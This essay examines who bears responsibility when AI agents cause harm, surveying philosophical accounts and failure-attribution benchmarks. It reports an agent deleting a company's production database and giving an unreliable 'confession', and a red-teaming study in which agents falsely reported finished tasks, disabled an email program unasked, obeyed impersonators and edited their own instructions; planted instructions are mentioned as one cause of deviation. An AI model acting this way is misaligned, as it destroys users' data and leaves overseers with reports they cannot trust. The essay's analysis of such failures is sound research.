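Matthias focuses mostly on the makers. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect and correct the program, but someone who trains a neural network can't, because the network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes to improve, so its maker can't remove them all beforehand. An agent acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may hear about a fault much later. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic,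 because simpler programs can't do the same work.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, Coeckelbergh (2019) explicitly assumes that AI systems lack the freedom and awareness that responsibility requires, and so are not responsible for what they do.

Unlike the robot dog, a language model usually does not keep learning while it works, so the model that deleted PocketOS's database was presumably the one Anthropic had tested. Its behaviour was still hard to predict because it depends on the text the model receives. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to agents. An agent may depart from its user's request because the model is misaligned, makes an error or invents a fact, or because an outsider has planted instructions in something it reads. Neither the developer nor the user can foresee the result,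 so an agent could commit a crime for which no one is responsible.

### One maker and one user are enough

If a hobbyist built the galloping robot dog alone and gave it to a neighbour, Matthias's argument would still apply, even though there would be no division of labour and no organisation that knew more than its members. A problem of many hands, by contrast, requires a group that is responsible as a whole.

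The remedies also differ. In the story of the poisonous firefighters' clothing, the researcher and the designer would have seen the danger if they had combined what they knew. The hobbyist and the neighbour could not have predicted that the dog would gallop, even if they had shared everything they knew.

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that the literature uses "gap" and "void" interchangeably, both for machines that are not moral agents and for groups whose members all have excuses. A chain of agents can have both problems at once. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), responsibility becomes diffuse across owners, users and designers when agents trigger one another's behaviour. An engineer working on such a chain may not know what other companies' agents will do, or what her own will do.

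### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias described only one gap out of four.

| Gap in | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A crash involving an automated car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their part to others | A doctor who cannot tell a patient why the diagnostic software reached its result |
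| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | A state agency that allocates welfare benefits with a private contractor's software |
| Active responsibility | People who know of their duty to prevent harm, and are able and motivated to fulfil it | A manager who sincerely believes that a product's effects on privacy are not her concern |

Matthias's argument is about culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the problem of many hands was creating culpability gaps in bureaucracies and corporations long before machines could learn. The other responsibility gaps have further causes. A doctor may be unable to explain a diagnosis because nobody understands the network used to make it, but also because the company that sells the network keeps its workings secret from competitors.

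A remedy for one gap may therefore do nothing for another. After the PocketOS deletion, Jer Crane could tell the rental firms what the agent had done but not why the model chose that command, since its "confession" was not reliable evidence. A court could order somebody to pay for the lost weekend, and the rental firms would still have no explanation. Even a perfect explanation would not make Railway's engineers feel any duty to add a delay.

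### What makers and users can foresee

The premise that makers and users lack control can be challenged because people often blame one another for ignoring a *kind* of risk, whereas Matthias asks whether makers and users could have predicted the machine's specific action. Thompson judged the oil executive for ignoring a kind of risk, and Anthropic could be criticized in the same way because it knew that its model sometimes used stray access tokens.

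In footnotes, Matthias denies that statistics answer the question, since knowing that 97% of elevators perform close to their best doesn't guarantee that the next one will. He also imagines an adaptive elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor and makes him miss an important meeting. He allows that the manufacturer may be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, though he calls this "a different point".

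Responsibility for selling a risky elevator differs from responsibility for stranding the executive, because these are different acts, but it still applies to many cases. Existing philosophical categories can explain why a developer is responsible if it knows its agent sometimes deletes things and neither warns customers nor restricts the agent. The gap remains only where everybody took reasonable precautions and the harm happened anyway.

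Some philosophers accept that remainder. Simpson and Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, observe that a bridge can collapse without anyone being culpable, and that society tolerates this if the engineers have made failure as rare as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes AI can have standards of reasonable care like those engineers have for bridges. It is unclear whether anyone can set them for AI in the same way.

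Another response is to design systems so that people regain control over them. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, require that at least one person involved in a system's design or use understands both what it can do and her own moral responsibility for its behaviour. Requiring a human to check every decision would be simpler, but Matthias objects that this is often impossible. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, which people use because there is no senior pathologist nearby. Agents raise a similar difficulty, because a company that must approve each of an agent's several hundred steps loses much of the benefit of using it. In a chain, it is also unclear where to put the person who understands the system, since the people who know the model and the people who know the database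 usually work for different companies.

### Whether a machine or a group could be responsible instead

A few authors reject the premise that the machine cannot be responsible. Christian List has argued that some AI systems resemble group agents, such as companies, and could bear a form of moral and legal responsibility. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives a practical reason to consider this. An AI with no identifiable human owner might cause harm, and the state and injured parties would then benefit from a way to hold the AI itself accountable. This would require extensive legal arrangements. An agent like the one at PocketOS has no money, so injured parties could not collect damages from it.

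Joan Llorca Albareda uses the disagreement about AI agency to argue that the responsibility gap is not a separate problem. *Uncovering the Gap* (2024), an extended abstract, considers three views of AI: that it is a moral agent and can be responsible, that it is a moral agent but cannot be responsible, and that it is not a moral agent and cannot be responsible. On the first view, AI should be understood in terms of responsible collective agency, as a company is. On the other two, the question of responsibility returns to the humans, and because there are many of them, it becomes the problem of many hands. The full article, *Uncovering the gap* (2025), reaches the same conclusion. Llorca Albareda still thinks AI adds something new, because people are now responsible for new things, such as huge databases and training criteria, and because the systems are so numerous and widespread.

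The hobbyist's robot dog seems to be a counterexample to the reduction, since only two people are involved with it. A defender could answer that hobbyists never work entirely alone, because their motors, code and training data come from other people. Nearly every AI product relies on other people's work in this way, so the reduction probably fits most actual cases.

Not all of these cases are problems of many hands, because a problem of many hands requires a responsible group. If everyone who contributed to the dog had met beforehand, pooled everything they knew and still been unable to predict the gallop, the group would have the same excuse as its members. The case would then be an example of Matthias's responsibility gap or of bad luck, like an avalanche that destroys a village.

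### Whether anything is missing

Daniel Tigard thinks there is no gap in such cases. *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* opposes both the pessimists who want a moratorium on AI and the optimists who try to bridge the gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's reasoning as two possibilities. If people can trace the machine's action to a human, that human is responsible and there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then nothing is, and it was unreasonable to demand somebody to blame.

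This view accepts Matthias's conclusion, at least for some cases, but denies that anything is missing. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Maximilian Kiener says that a gap requires both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, for example, but there is no gap because nobody needs to be. Tigard's argument shows that the absence may be unavoidable, but it doesn't settle whether responsibility is needed. A company that puts an agent to work has chosen to create a risk and expects to profit from it, which seems a good reason to want the company to take some responsibility.

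Tigard does not want to excuse people from responsibility. In a later paper he writes that often no one really deserves punishment for technological harms, but that there may still be good reason for someone to "take" responsibility. Tigard (2021), in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, also suggests building some devices to recognise and respond to demands for reasons. He concedes that a machine does not have reasons in the way humans do, a difficulty that the PocketOS agent's "confession" illustrates.

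### Gaps worth having

Danaher agrees that machines create responsibility gaps and argues that people should welcome some of them. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, faces a tragic choice in Danaher's sense, because she leaves a real duty unfulfilled whichever patient she saves. She can persuade herself that the choice wasn't really tragic, hand it to somebody else, or make it and live with it, but each option has a drawback. Handing it to another person only moves the burden to them. A Jotwell review of Danaher's paper explains that a machine might be better because it would spare the few individuals who otherwise make such choices for everyone. But it would spare them only if no human is responsible for what the machine decides, so this benefit requires a responsibility gap.

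Danaher claims only that this is sometimes worthwhile, and admits that some designs make the burden heavier. If an engineer has to write the machine's rule, she makes the tragic choice herself, in advance, for thousands of patients.

Benjamin Lang, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby (2023), also writing about healthcare, argue that responsibility gaps cause serious moral problems if nobody addresses them. They propose that the people involved voluntarily accept some responsibility, even for things that are not strictly their fault. That would give the patient's family somebody to turn to, but it would also bring back part of the burden that Danaher hoped to lift.

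Danaher's argument concerns tragic choices between duties, so it covers few of the harms that agents do in business. Deleting a customer's database, for example, involves no such choice because no duty supports the deletion.

### Answering for a harm without being at fault

Kiener proposes dropping the premise that all responsibility requires control. He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child in an accident he could not have foreseen. On Matthias's account, the driver is no more responsible than the technician who lost the Mars vehicle. Yet most people would be appalled if he told the child's parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him.

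Kiener concludes that the driver is *answerable*. The parents are entitled to ask him what happened and what care he took, and he is obliged to tell them. He may need to say only that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control.

According to Kiener, a person is morally answerable for a harm if two clauses are both true:

- causation: she caused the harm or contributed to it;
- obligation: she already had a duty to guard against harm of that type.

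Neither clause refers to fault. A driver who takes due care must still explain himself if he hits someone, which is why Kiener calls this *strict* answerability. It is milder than strict liability in law because the driver escapes blame if he proves that he took due care.

The argument for this view builds on an idea of the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when someone fails to act on a reason, it remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who was going to take the children to the beach today but can't should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver's precautions were meant to keep people safe but failed. The next best thing he can do is face the parents, because walking away would add disrespect to the injury.

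Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive. David Shoemaker, a leading theorist of answerability, holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and a blameless accident doesn't reflect the driver's. Someone who agrees with Shoemaker could say that the driver owes the parents kindness and information, but that this duty isn't responsibility. The disagreement may make little difference to the parents as long as the driver comes to see them.

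The lorry case had only one driver, so Kiener also has to show that his view holds when a harm has many causes. He imagines a self-driving car whose software, written by Carol, speeds up when the road looks clear and occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each answer for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others share it. The size of a contribution can affect how strong the duty to answer is, and whom to ask first, but not whether the duty exists.

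In another version, Dan's settings make the car speed up and crash. Carol has written a faulty backup system that would have caused the same crash if Dan's settings had not. Only Dan has to answer for the crash, since Carol's system never took effect.

### The two clauses in a chain of agents

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent, while paying the month's invoices, sends 900 euros to the wrong one of two suppliers with almost identical names. Everybody took reasonable care, but the unpaid supplier still wants to know who owes it an answer.

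| Party | Contribution | Relevant duty | Answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trained the model that confused the names | To guard against common errors in the work it sells the model for | Yes, if that work includes bookkeeping |
| Orchestrator's maker | Built the software that sent the payment order | To build in checks on actions that matter | Yes |
| Bank | Moved the money | To stop payments the customer has not authorised | Doubtful, since the agent had permission to pay |
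| Operator | Put the agent in charge of payments | To pay its suppliers | Yes |
| Bookkeeper | Made the request | To take care over the payments she starts | Yes |
| Unpaid supplier | Traded under a confusing name | None that covers this harm | No |

Every party meets the causation clause, so only the obligation clause can distinguish between them, and the result depends on how broadly each duty is described. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses an AI system shares a duty to guard against the risks normally associated with the activity, and has further duties that depend on their role. This is easy to accept for a self-driving car, because everyone knows that cars can hit people. But a general-purpose language model has no single normal activity, so its developer could accept a duty to prevent dangerous output and still deny that it ever had a duty to prevent mix-ups in other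 companies' accounts.

Responsible parties can also be hard to identify in practice. If the agent had delegated the name matching to another company's agent, that company would be answerable too, but the supplier would probably never learn that it existed.

Even so, on Kiener's account, the rental firms were entitled to ask Cursor and Anthropic to explain their part in the PocketOS deletion before anyone had found the two companies at fault, provided that guarding against destructive commands was part of the companies' job. Coeckelbergh likewise argues that AI systems should be explainable both because the people affected are entitled to reasons and because the people in charge ought to know what they are doing.

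### Whether abundance solves the problem

Kiener thinks the problem with AI is an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, because so many parties are answerable. He acknowledges that this creates a dilemma. Holding everyone answerable is impractical. A supplier missing 900 euros, for example, is not going to interview four companies and a bookkeeper. But singling out a few parties would be arbitrary and unjust.

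His solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. Kiener and others had already argued that a person can make herself responsible for a harm by declaring that she is. Critics objected that responsibility cannot come from nothing, but this objection does not apply if everyone in the chain is already answerable. A company that volunteers gives the others permission to turn to it first, and they do it no injustice by accepting. This works well when a company values its reputation or its relationship with the victim. Otherwise the company has an obvious reason to keep quiet, and Coeckelbergh warns that parties may misrepresent what they contributed.

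Some critics will say that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that a good practice of answering makes blame unnecessary, unless the answers reveal that somebody was at fault. This is persuasive for accidents that really were nobody's fault, because blaming people who did nothing wrong would be unjust.

His argument helps less in deciding who should pay. Four companies and a bookkeeper could each give the supplier a sincere explanation, and the supplier would still be 900 euros short. Gardner's principle helps a little, because the operator still owes the debt and paying the right supplier late is the next best thing to paying it on time. But if the wrong supplier never returns the money, someone in the chain has to bear the loss, and an abundance of answerable parties does not settle who.

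The explanations may also be worth less than the lorry driver's, partly because he faces the parents in person, which is hard for him. *Find the Gap* argues that people inside large automated systems rarely occupy roles that expose them to those they might harm. A company can meet its duty to answer by reusing a letter its lawyers wrote for an earlier victim.

The abundance view does make progress on timing. Blame has to wait until somebody has shown fault, which is hard for outsiders when the companies they suspect hold the evidence. A duty to answer applies from the start and can bring out the evidence that separates a faultless accident from a concealed mistake, but only if that evidence exists. If Cursor kept no record of which checks ran on 24 April, it could acknowledge having a part in the deletion but could not say what that part was.

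## Finding the cause when the fault lies in an interaction

Anyone who has to explain their part in a harm must first find out what that part was. Under the ordinary test of causation, an act is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. All four companies in the PocketOS case met this test, but in other chains no one does.

### Everyone, or no one

Suppose that an agent's software requires a person to approve every deletion, and that the cloud service waits 48 hours before carrying one out. Either safeguard alone would be enough to save the customer's data. Then both fail, the agent sends a mistaken deletion command, and the data is lost. The data would have survived if either safeguard had worked, or if the model had not generated the command. Under the test, the maker of the agent's software, the cloud company and the model developer therefore each caused the loss.

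Now suppose that each safeguard works only with the other. The cloud service should wait 48 hours before deleting data, and the agent's software should alert the customer, who can then cancel the deletion. Neither company has built its part. With only the delay, the customer would not have known to cancel, and an alert alone would have arrived after the data was gone. Each company can truthfully say that its own safeguard would have made no difference, so neither counts as a cause under the test, even though together they left the customer unprotected.

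Braham and van Hees's test counts something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Both omissions pass this test, as did the actions of the three firms that poisoned the river. But the test treats all causes alike, so it can't distinguish a company whose safeguard alone would have saved the data from one whose safeguard would have worked only in combination with someone else's.

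### Degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, grade causes by how close each one came to deciding the outcome. Their example is an election with 11 voters. If Mr B beats Mr G by 6 to 5, any of his supporters could have reversed the result by switching. If he wins 11 to 0, no single voter could have reversed it, so the ordinary test finds no cause of his victory. But if five voters had switched, the count would have been 6 to 5, and any of his six remaining supporters could have reversed the result.

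An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

**1 / (1 + k)**

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different before the outcome depended on the act. Those changes must not alter the outcome by themselves. If no set of changes would make the outcome depend on the act, the act is not a cause and its degree is 0.

| Act or omission | k | Degree |
|---|---|---|
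| A vote for Mr B when he wins 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 |
| A vote for Mr B when he wins 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 |
| A vote for Mr G when Mr B wins 6 to 5 | None | 0 |
| Failure of the approval step, or of the delay, when either would have saved the data | 0 | 1 each |
| Lack of the delay, or of the alert, when only both together would have saved the data | 1 | 1/2 each |

In the last row, the lack of a delay matters only if the alert is in place, and the lack of an alert matters only if the delay is in place. The model's command has a degree of 1 in both versions of the accident, because the deletion would not have happened without it.

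The same calculation works for good outcomes. When the approval step and the delay both work, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the survival of the data, because the data would be lost only if both failed. Chockler and Halpern suggest using this to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If a component has a degree of 1, its failure alone is enough to lose the data, and an engineer can work this out before an accident happens.

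The numbers are less suited to dividing up damages, because a degree of 1/2 doesn't mean that a company owes half of them. In the 6 to 5 election, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, for a total of 6. Halpern's later review, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), stresses that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities.

Degrees of responsibility also depend on how one describes the case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. If the description includes only the two throws and the broken bottle, each of them has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree drops to 0, and Suzy's is either 1 or 1/2, depending on whether it is reasonable to imagine Billy throwing and missing. Billy's 0 agrees with Kiener's view of Carol, whose faulty backup system never took effect. But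 two companies whose agents both sent the same deletion command could argue for a long time about which description to use.

The definition so far does not account for what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as her *expected* degree of responsibility, given what she believed before she acted. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and none of them knows which rifle holds the only live bullet, the one who fired it has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects has no blame for a death they cause if it is judged by what he believed, but a great deal if it is judged by what he ought to have known. PocketOS is in much the same position over the token it left in a file. The calculation is easy once someone has decided which beliefs to use, but the parties would argue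 about that decision.

### Blame that falls on a group first

These definitions start with a single act, which is a problem when everyone expects everyone else to misbehave. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen who share a lake. If ten or more overfish, all the fish will die. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish, so he does too, and the fish die. His own restraint would have changed almost nothing, so his individual blame is close to 0. Yet it seems wrong to conclude that nobody was to blame for the loss of the fish.

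They therefore assess the group before its members. They compare how likely the harm was as things stood with how likely it would have been if the group had coordinated. Then they reduce the result if coordination was expensive:

**group blame = (fall in probability) × (N − extra cost) / N**

Here *N* sets how far cost counts as an excuse. Suppose an agreement would have cut the chance of losing the fish from 0.9 to 0.1, at a cost of a quarter of *N*. The group's blame is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6. If the fishermen had no common language, the cost would be enormous and the blame would fall almost to 0.

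This helps clarify the requirement that companies in a chain could reasonably have been expected to organise themselves. The maker of a coding agent and a large cloud company can easily email each other, but two companies whose agents meet during a task may not know there is anyone to contact.

To divide the group's blame, Friedenberg and Halpern use the Shapley value, a standard method from cooperative game theory. Each member's share is the average amount it adds to the group's blame when members join one at a time, taken over every possible order. Suppose the two companies that failed to build the delay and the alert have a joint blame of 0.6. If neither could have done anything alone, each gets 0.3. But suppose the cloud company could have sent its own alerts, at greater expense, and would have a blame of 0.4 if judged alone. It adds 0.4 when it joins first and 0.6 when it joins second,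 so it gets 0.5. The other company adds nothing when it joins first and 0.2 when it joins second, so it gets 0.1.

These shares add up to the total, unlike the degrees of responsibility. People who did nothing wrong can also get a share. In one example, a committee rejects a bill that all its members wanted to pass, and a member who voted for it gets a small share (0.022 of a total of 0.157) because she could have put pressure on the others.

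Some philosophers would reject the division altogether. Friedenberg and Halpern mention David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients rather than a fixed amount from each. They also admit that it is unclear whose beliefs should count when judging a group. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov, 2018) sets a stricter condition on what a group must know: it is to blame only if it had a way to prevent the harm, knew that it had one, and knew what it was. Companies that had never heard of each other would not meet that condition, even if the remedy looks easy afterwards.

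### Failures without a defective part

An engineer could at least identify the missing delay and alert as gaps. In an interaction failure, each component works as specified, but the way they combine causes harm.

Suppose the bookkeeper's payment software resends any order that the bank has not confirmed within 30 seconds, a sensible precaution because messages sometimes get lost. The bank treats two orders with the same reference number as one payment, but the payment software gives every message a new reference number. Both behaviors are documented. On a busy evening the bank takes 40 seconds to confirm an order, which is within its published limits. The software resends the order, and the supplier receives 1,800 euros instead of 900.

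Under the ordinary test, the 30-second limit, the new reference number and the slow confirmation are all causes of the second payment. Each has a degree of responsibility of 1, because changing it alone would have prevented that payment. The degree of responsibility doesn't help to decide who did wrong, which depends on whose job it was to make sure that the payment software and the bank's interface agreed. It may not have been anyone's job.

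Interaction failures also make it harder to say what a company should have foreseen. A company can test its product against its own specification and find nothing wrong, because the fault exists only when the product is combined with others. There are far too many combinations to test. The 950 servers in Anthropic's directory alone form about 450,000 pairs, and an agent may use a dozen of them in one task.

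That is a good excuse for not predicting this particular double payment, but a weaker one for not considering double payments at all, since resending messages is a well-known cause of duplicates. Thompson's oil executive was in a similar position.

Some parties are also better placed than others to foresee such failures. The bank sees two valid orders. Under the Model Context Protocol, only the host has information about all the servers an agent is using, so the maker of the payment software has the best chance of noticing a conflict. It could have read the bank's documentation, but the bank could hardly have read that of every program that might send it an order.

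### The "Accountability Horizon" theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) argue in *The Accountability Horizon* that in some systems no division of responsibility can be acceptable, however good the evidence. Their title reuses a phrase from Cobbe, Veale and Singh, who meant the limit of what one company can see along a chain, but Tibebu and Shemtaga use it to mean a level of autonomy.

They model people and AI agents as a network, with an arrow wherever one member's output influences another. Each AI agent has two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy measures how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and epistemic autonomy measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Multiplying them gives its *compound autonomy*. An acceptable division of responsibility must meet four requirements:

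- only members whose actions affected the outcome get a share;
- nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome;
- at least one share is above some minimum;
- the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies to loops that contain at least one person and one AI agent. Members of a loop react to one another, so predicting the outcome means predicting agents that are partly unpredictable. If every AI agent in the loop has a compound autonomy of at least *A*, then according to Tibebu and Shemtaga no member can predict the outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*. Nobody's share can exceed that either, so the shares of *n* members add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*). They have to add up to 1, which is impossible if

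**A > 1 − 1/n**

where *n* is the size of the smallest such loop. For a loop of three the threshold is about 0.67. If *A* is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.9 for a loop of ten. A one-way chain, in which no influence returns to an earlier member, is exempt at any level of autonomy.

None of the three worked examples crosses the threshold. A hospital system scores 0.175 and a group of trading agents scores 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.67, and an office in which officials review everything the AI writes has no loop. The trading group crosses the threshold only after Tibebu and Shemtaga increase the agents' autonomy. These scores are illustrations, since nobody has measured them in a working system. The accompanying tests on 3,000 artificial networks check only that the formulas behave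 as derived, not how real deployments behave.

Loops are common in practice. A user who replies to an agent's output, for example, forms a loop with the agent. But the PocketOS deletion ran in one direction, from the agent's command to the loss of the data, in nine seconds. The model also depends on connections staying fixed and feedback dying down. Connections change when agents find one another during a task, and feedback does not die down when agents drive each other to extremes.

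A more basic difficulty is that the cap on shares would rule out blame in cases that have nothing to do with AI. A drunk driver may have one chance in a thousand of killing somebody on the way home. If he does, his share of the responsibility could be no more than a thousandth, and the rest would belong to nobody. The requirements conflict in this way for almost any rare accident. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that an acceptable division always exists below their threshold, but only by assuming that the members' chances of predicting the outcome add up to at least 1. The usual approach is to ask whether somebody should have foreseen that kind of harm, without reducing their responsibility because the harm was unlikely.

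The model also assigns shares of responsibility to software. The loop in the hospital example contains one physician and two AI agents, and the physician's share can be at most 0.825. Anyone who thinks that programs cannot be responsible will therefore see a responsibility gap in this example, even though it is far below the threshold.

I would therefore treat the theorem less as a limit on what courts or investigators can do than as a warning about design, because people who have to react to agents that are reacting to them will find the result hard to predict. Records can still be useful, since on Tibebu and Shemtaga's own definitions anything that makes an agent's beliefs easier to predict also lowers its autonomy. Their claim that audits cannot help applies only at a fixed level of autonomy.

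### Tracing responsibility among live agents

*Agents of Chaos* studies what goes wrong when agents run continuously among people. Six agents had their own email accounts and a shared chat service, and could run commands on their own virtual machines. Four ran on the open model Kimi K2.5, and two on Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. For two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail, and wrote up eleven cases in which they succeeded.

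Some of the agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed they had not. One agent, trying to keep a secret, had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its email program instead, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. An investigator who relied on the agents' own reports would have misunderstood several of the failures, which is a stronger reason for caution about "confessions" like the one Crane published.

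It was also hard to tell who was giving the orders. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and impersonating an owner could work. The paper therefore distinguishes the identity a chat account displays from verified authority. If a log records only the display name, investigators could blame an owner for an impersonator's orders.

The agents could edit the files containing their operating instructions, so an investigator would need the versions in place at the time of the failure. Unsafe practices also spread between agents, so the investigator might have to trace one back to a different agent with a different owner. Although the agents were described as autonomous, people started most of their actions and often restarted scheduled jobs that had failed.

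The study does not show how common such failures are, because the researchers were trying to cause them. The agents also resisted some attempts, including a request to help fake the sender of an email. The researchers had unusually good evidence, since they ran the machines and could compare what an agent reported with what it had done. Someone investigating a failure across a chain of companies would have only the records that each company had kept and was willing to hand over.

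### How well software can find the failing step

Reading long logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models instead. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a test set of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. Each spent 23 to 31 hours on this, and they were unsure about 15 to 30% of their answers before discussing them.

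A mistake counts as decisive when correcting it, and adjusting everything afterwards to match, would have made the task succeed. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is treated as the decisive one. This is the ordinary test of causation with a rule for breaking ties. In 2025, the best methods correctly identified the agent responsible in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%.

Results have improved a good deal since then. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which used Claude Opus 5, has the best result for identifying the step on the shorter runs in Who&When. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, got the best results on the longer runs by simply asking recent models for the answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*,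 built a separate test set, TraceElephant, from 220 failures with complete records.

| Test | Source | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best methods of 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, shorter runs | *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, longer runs, Claude Opus 5 | Zheng and colleagues | 82.1% | 35.7% |
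| TraceElephant, complete traces | Chen and colleagues | 65.9% | 30.3% |

The percentages for the longer runs imply a sample of only 28, so Opus 5 found the right step 10 times and the older Opus 4.8 found it 11 times. Accuracy may improve even without better models. Zheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the internal activity of small open models. On the shorter runs, one of these classifiers found the failing step 47.6% of the time, while the model it read named the step 14.3% of the time at best.

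A model can name the right agent without finding the step where the run went wrong. In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-4o, an older model, named the right agent in 59.8% of the longer runs but the right step in only 6.9%. It was therefore often blaming the right agent for the wrong reason, which would be a poor basis for an accusation.

Some much higher scores reflect the test more than the method. *ReCast* (2026), a method trained for this task, finds the faulty step in 84.1% of runs in one test set, AFTraj-2K, but in 35.7% at best on TraceElephant. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which methods score highest on AFTraj depends on its mix of failures. In parts of another set, Who&When Pro, researchers planted the errors, and the faulty step can be recognized by its wording, so a classifier that reads one step at a time finds it in 95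 to 100% of those runs.

Often there is no decisive step to find. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures by agents doing customer service for an airline and a shop. An action put the goal out of reach in only 66 of them (11.1%). In the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and the failure was by convention labelled at the point where it stopped. Always choosing the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96% of the time on their data.

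All these tests are also easier than settling a dispute between companies, because each system had one team that ran it and held its records. An "agent" in these tests may be only one part of a system, such as the part that browses the web. Correctly tracing a failure to that part doesn't show whether the fault lies with the model developer, the maker of the agent's software or the website.

### What a trace should record

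Better records help. Each TraceElephant trace stores the task, the design of the system and the instructions and tools given to each agent. For every step it then records:

- a step number and the identity of the agent;
- everything the agent received as input;
- everything it produced;
- for each use of a tool, its name, the inputs, the result and whether the call succeeded.

When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs and background information, leaving little more than the agents' outputs, accuracy in identifying the faulty step fell from 30% to 17%, and accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 66% to 54%. They also estimate that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, because its logs omit the inputs. If an agent sends a wrong figure to a bank, a developer can't tell from the output alone whether the agent invented the figure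 or received it from someone else. Rerunning the system from a suspect step raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from the original 30% to 33%.

Within one company, software between the agents and the model can collect all of this automatically. Between companies, no single party has all of it, and protocols such as MCP and Agent2Agent deliberately keep some of it private. Trace Context, a World Wide Web Consortium standard, already lets ordinary web services attach an identifier to a request and pass it from service to service. If every company in a chain kept that identifier in its logs, an investigator could match the logs afterwards without the companies having to publish them to one another.

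The trace also has to show who acted. The token in the PocketOS case showed Railway that the command had PocketOS's permission, but not that an agent was using it or that nobody had asked for the deletion. A useful identity standard would record which agent made a call, which company runs it, who gave it the task and what it was allowed to do at the time. Agent2Agent's signed cards cover only part of this, since a genuine agent can still exceed its instructions.

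Standards for the rest are at an early stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an initiative on agents. *Agents of Chaos* reports that its priorities are identity, authorisation and security. Agent2Agent has many backers, but we can't tell from that how many sign their cards, keep complete traces or would give those traces to an injured customer. A company that expects to be sued may also prefer not to keep records that could be used as evidence.

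### What a perfect trace leaves undecided

Even experts with the complete record disagree about which steps caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three experienced engineers complete traces of 289 runs and asked them to mark every step that led to failure. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one engineer marked 56.1%. Many disagreements came from different ideas of how the agents should have done the job. For example, one engineer might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another might see nothing wrong with writing code.

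This probably overstates the problem, because people who can mark as many steps as they like will differ over the minor ones. The annotators of TraceElephant, who had to choose one agent and one step for each failure, agreed considerably more often, and more often about the agent than about the step. But they were following a rule that contains a judgement about responsibility. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through, Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the failure was avoidable until then. Applying their own rule to the same trace, Zhang and colleagues would blame the agent that invented the fact.

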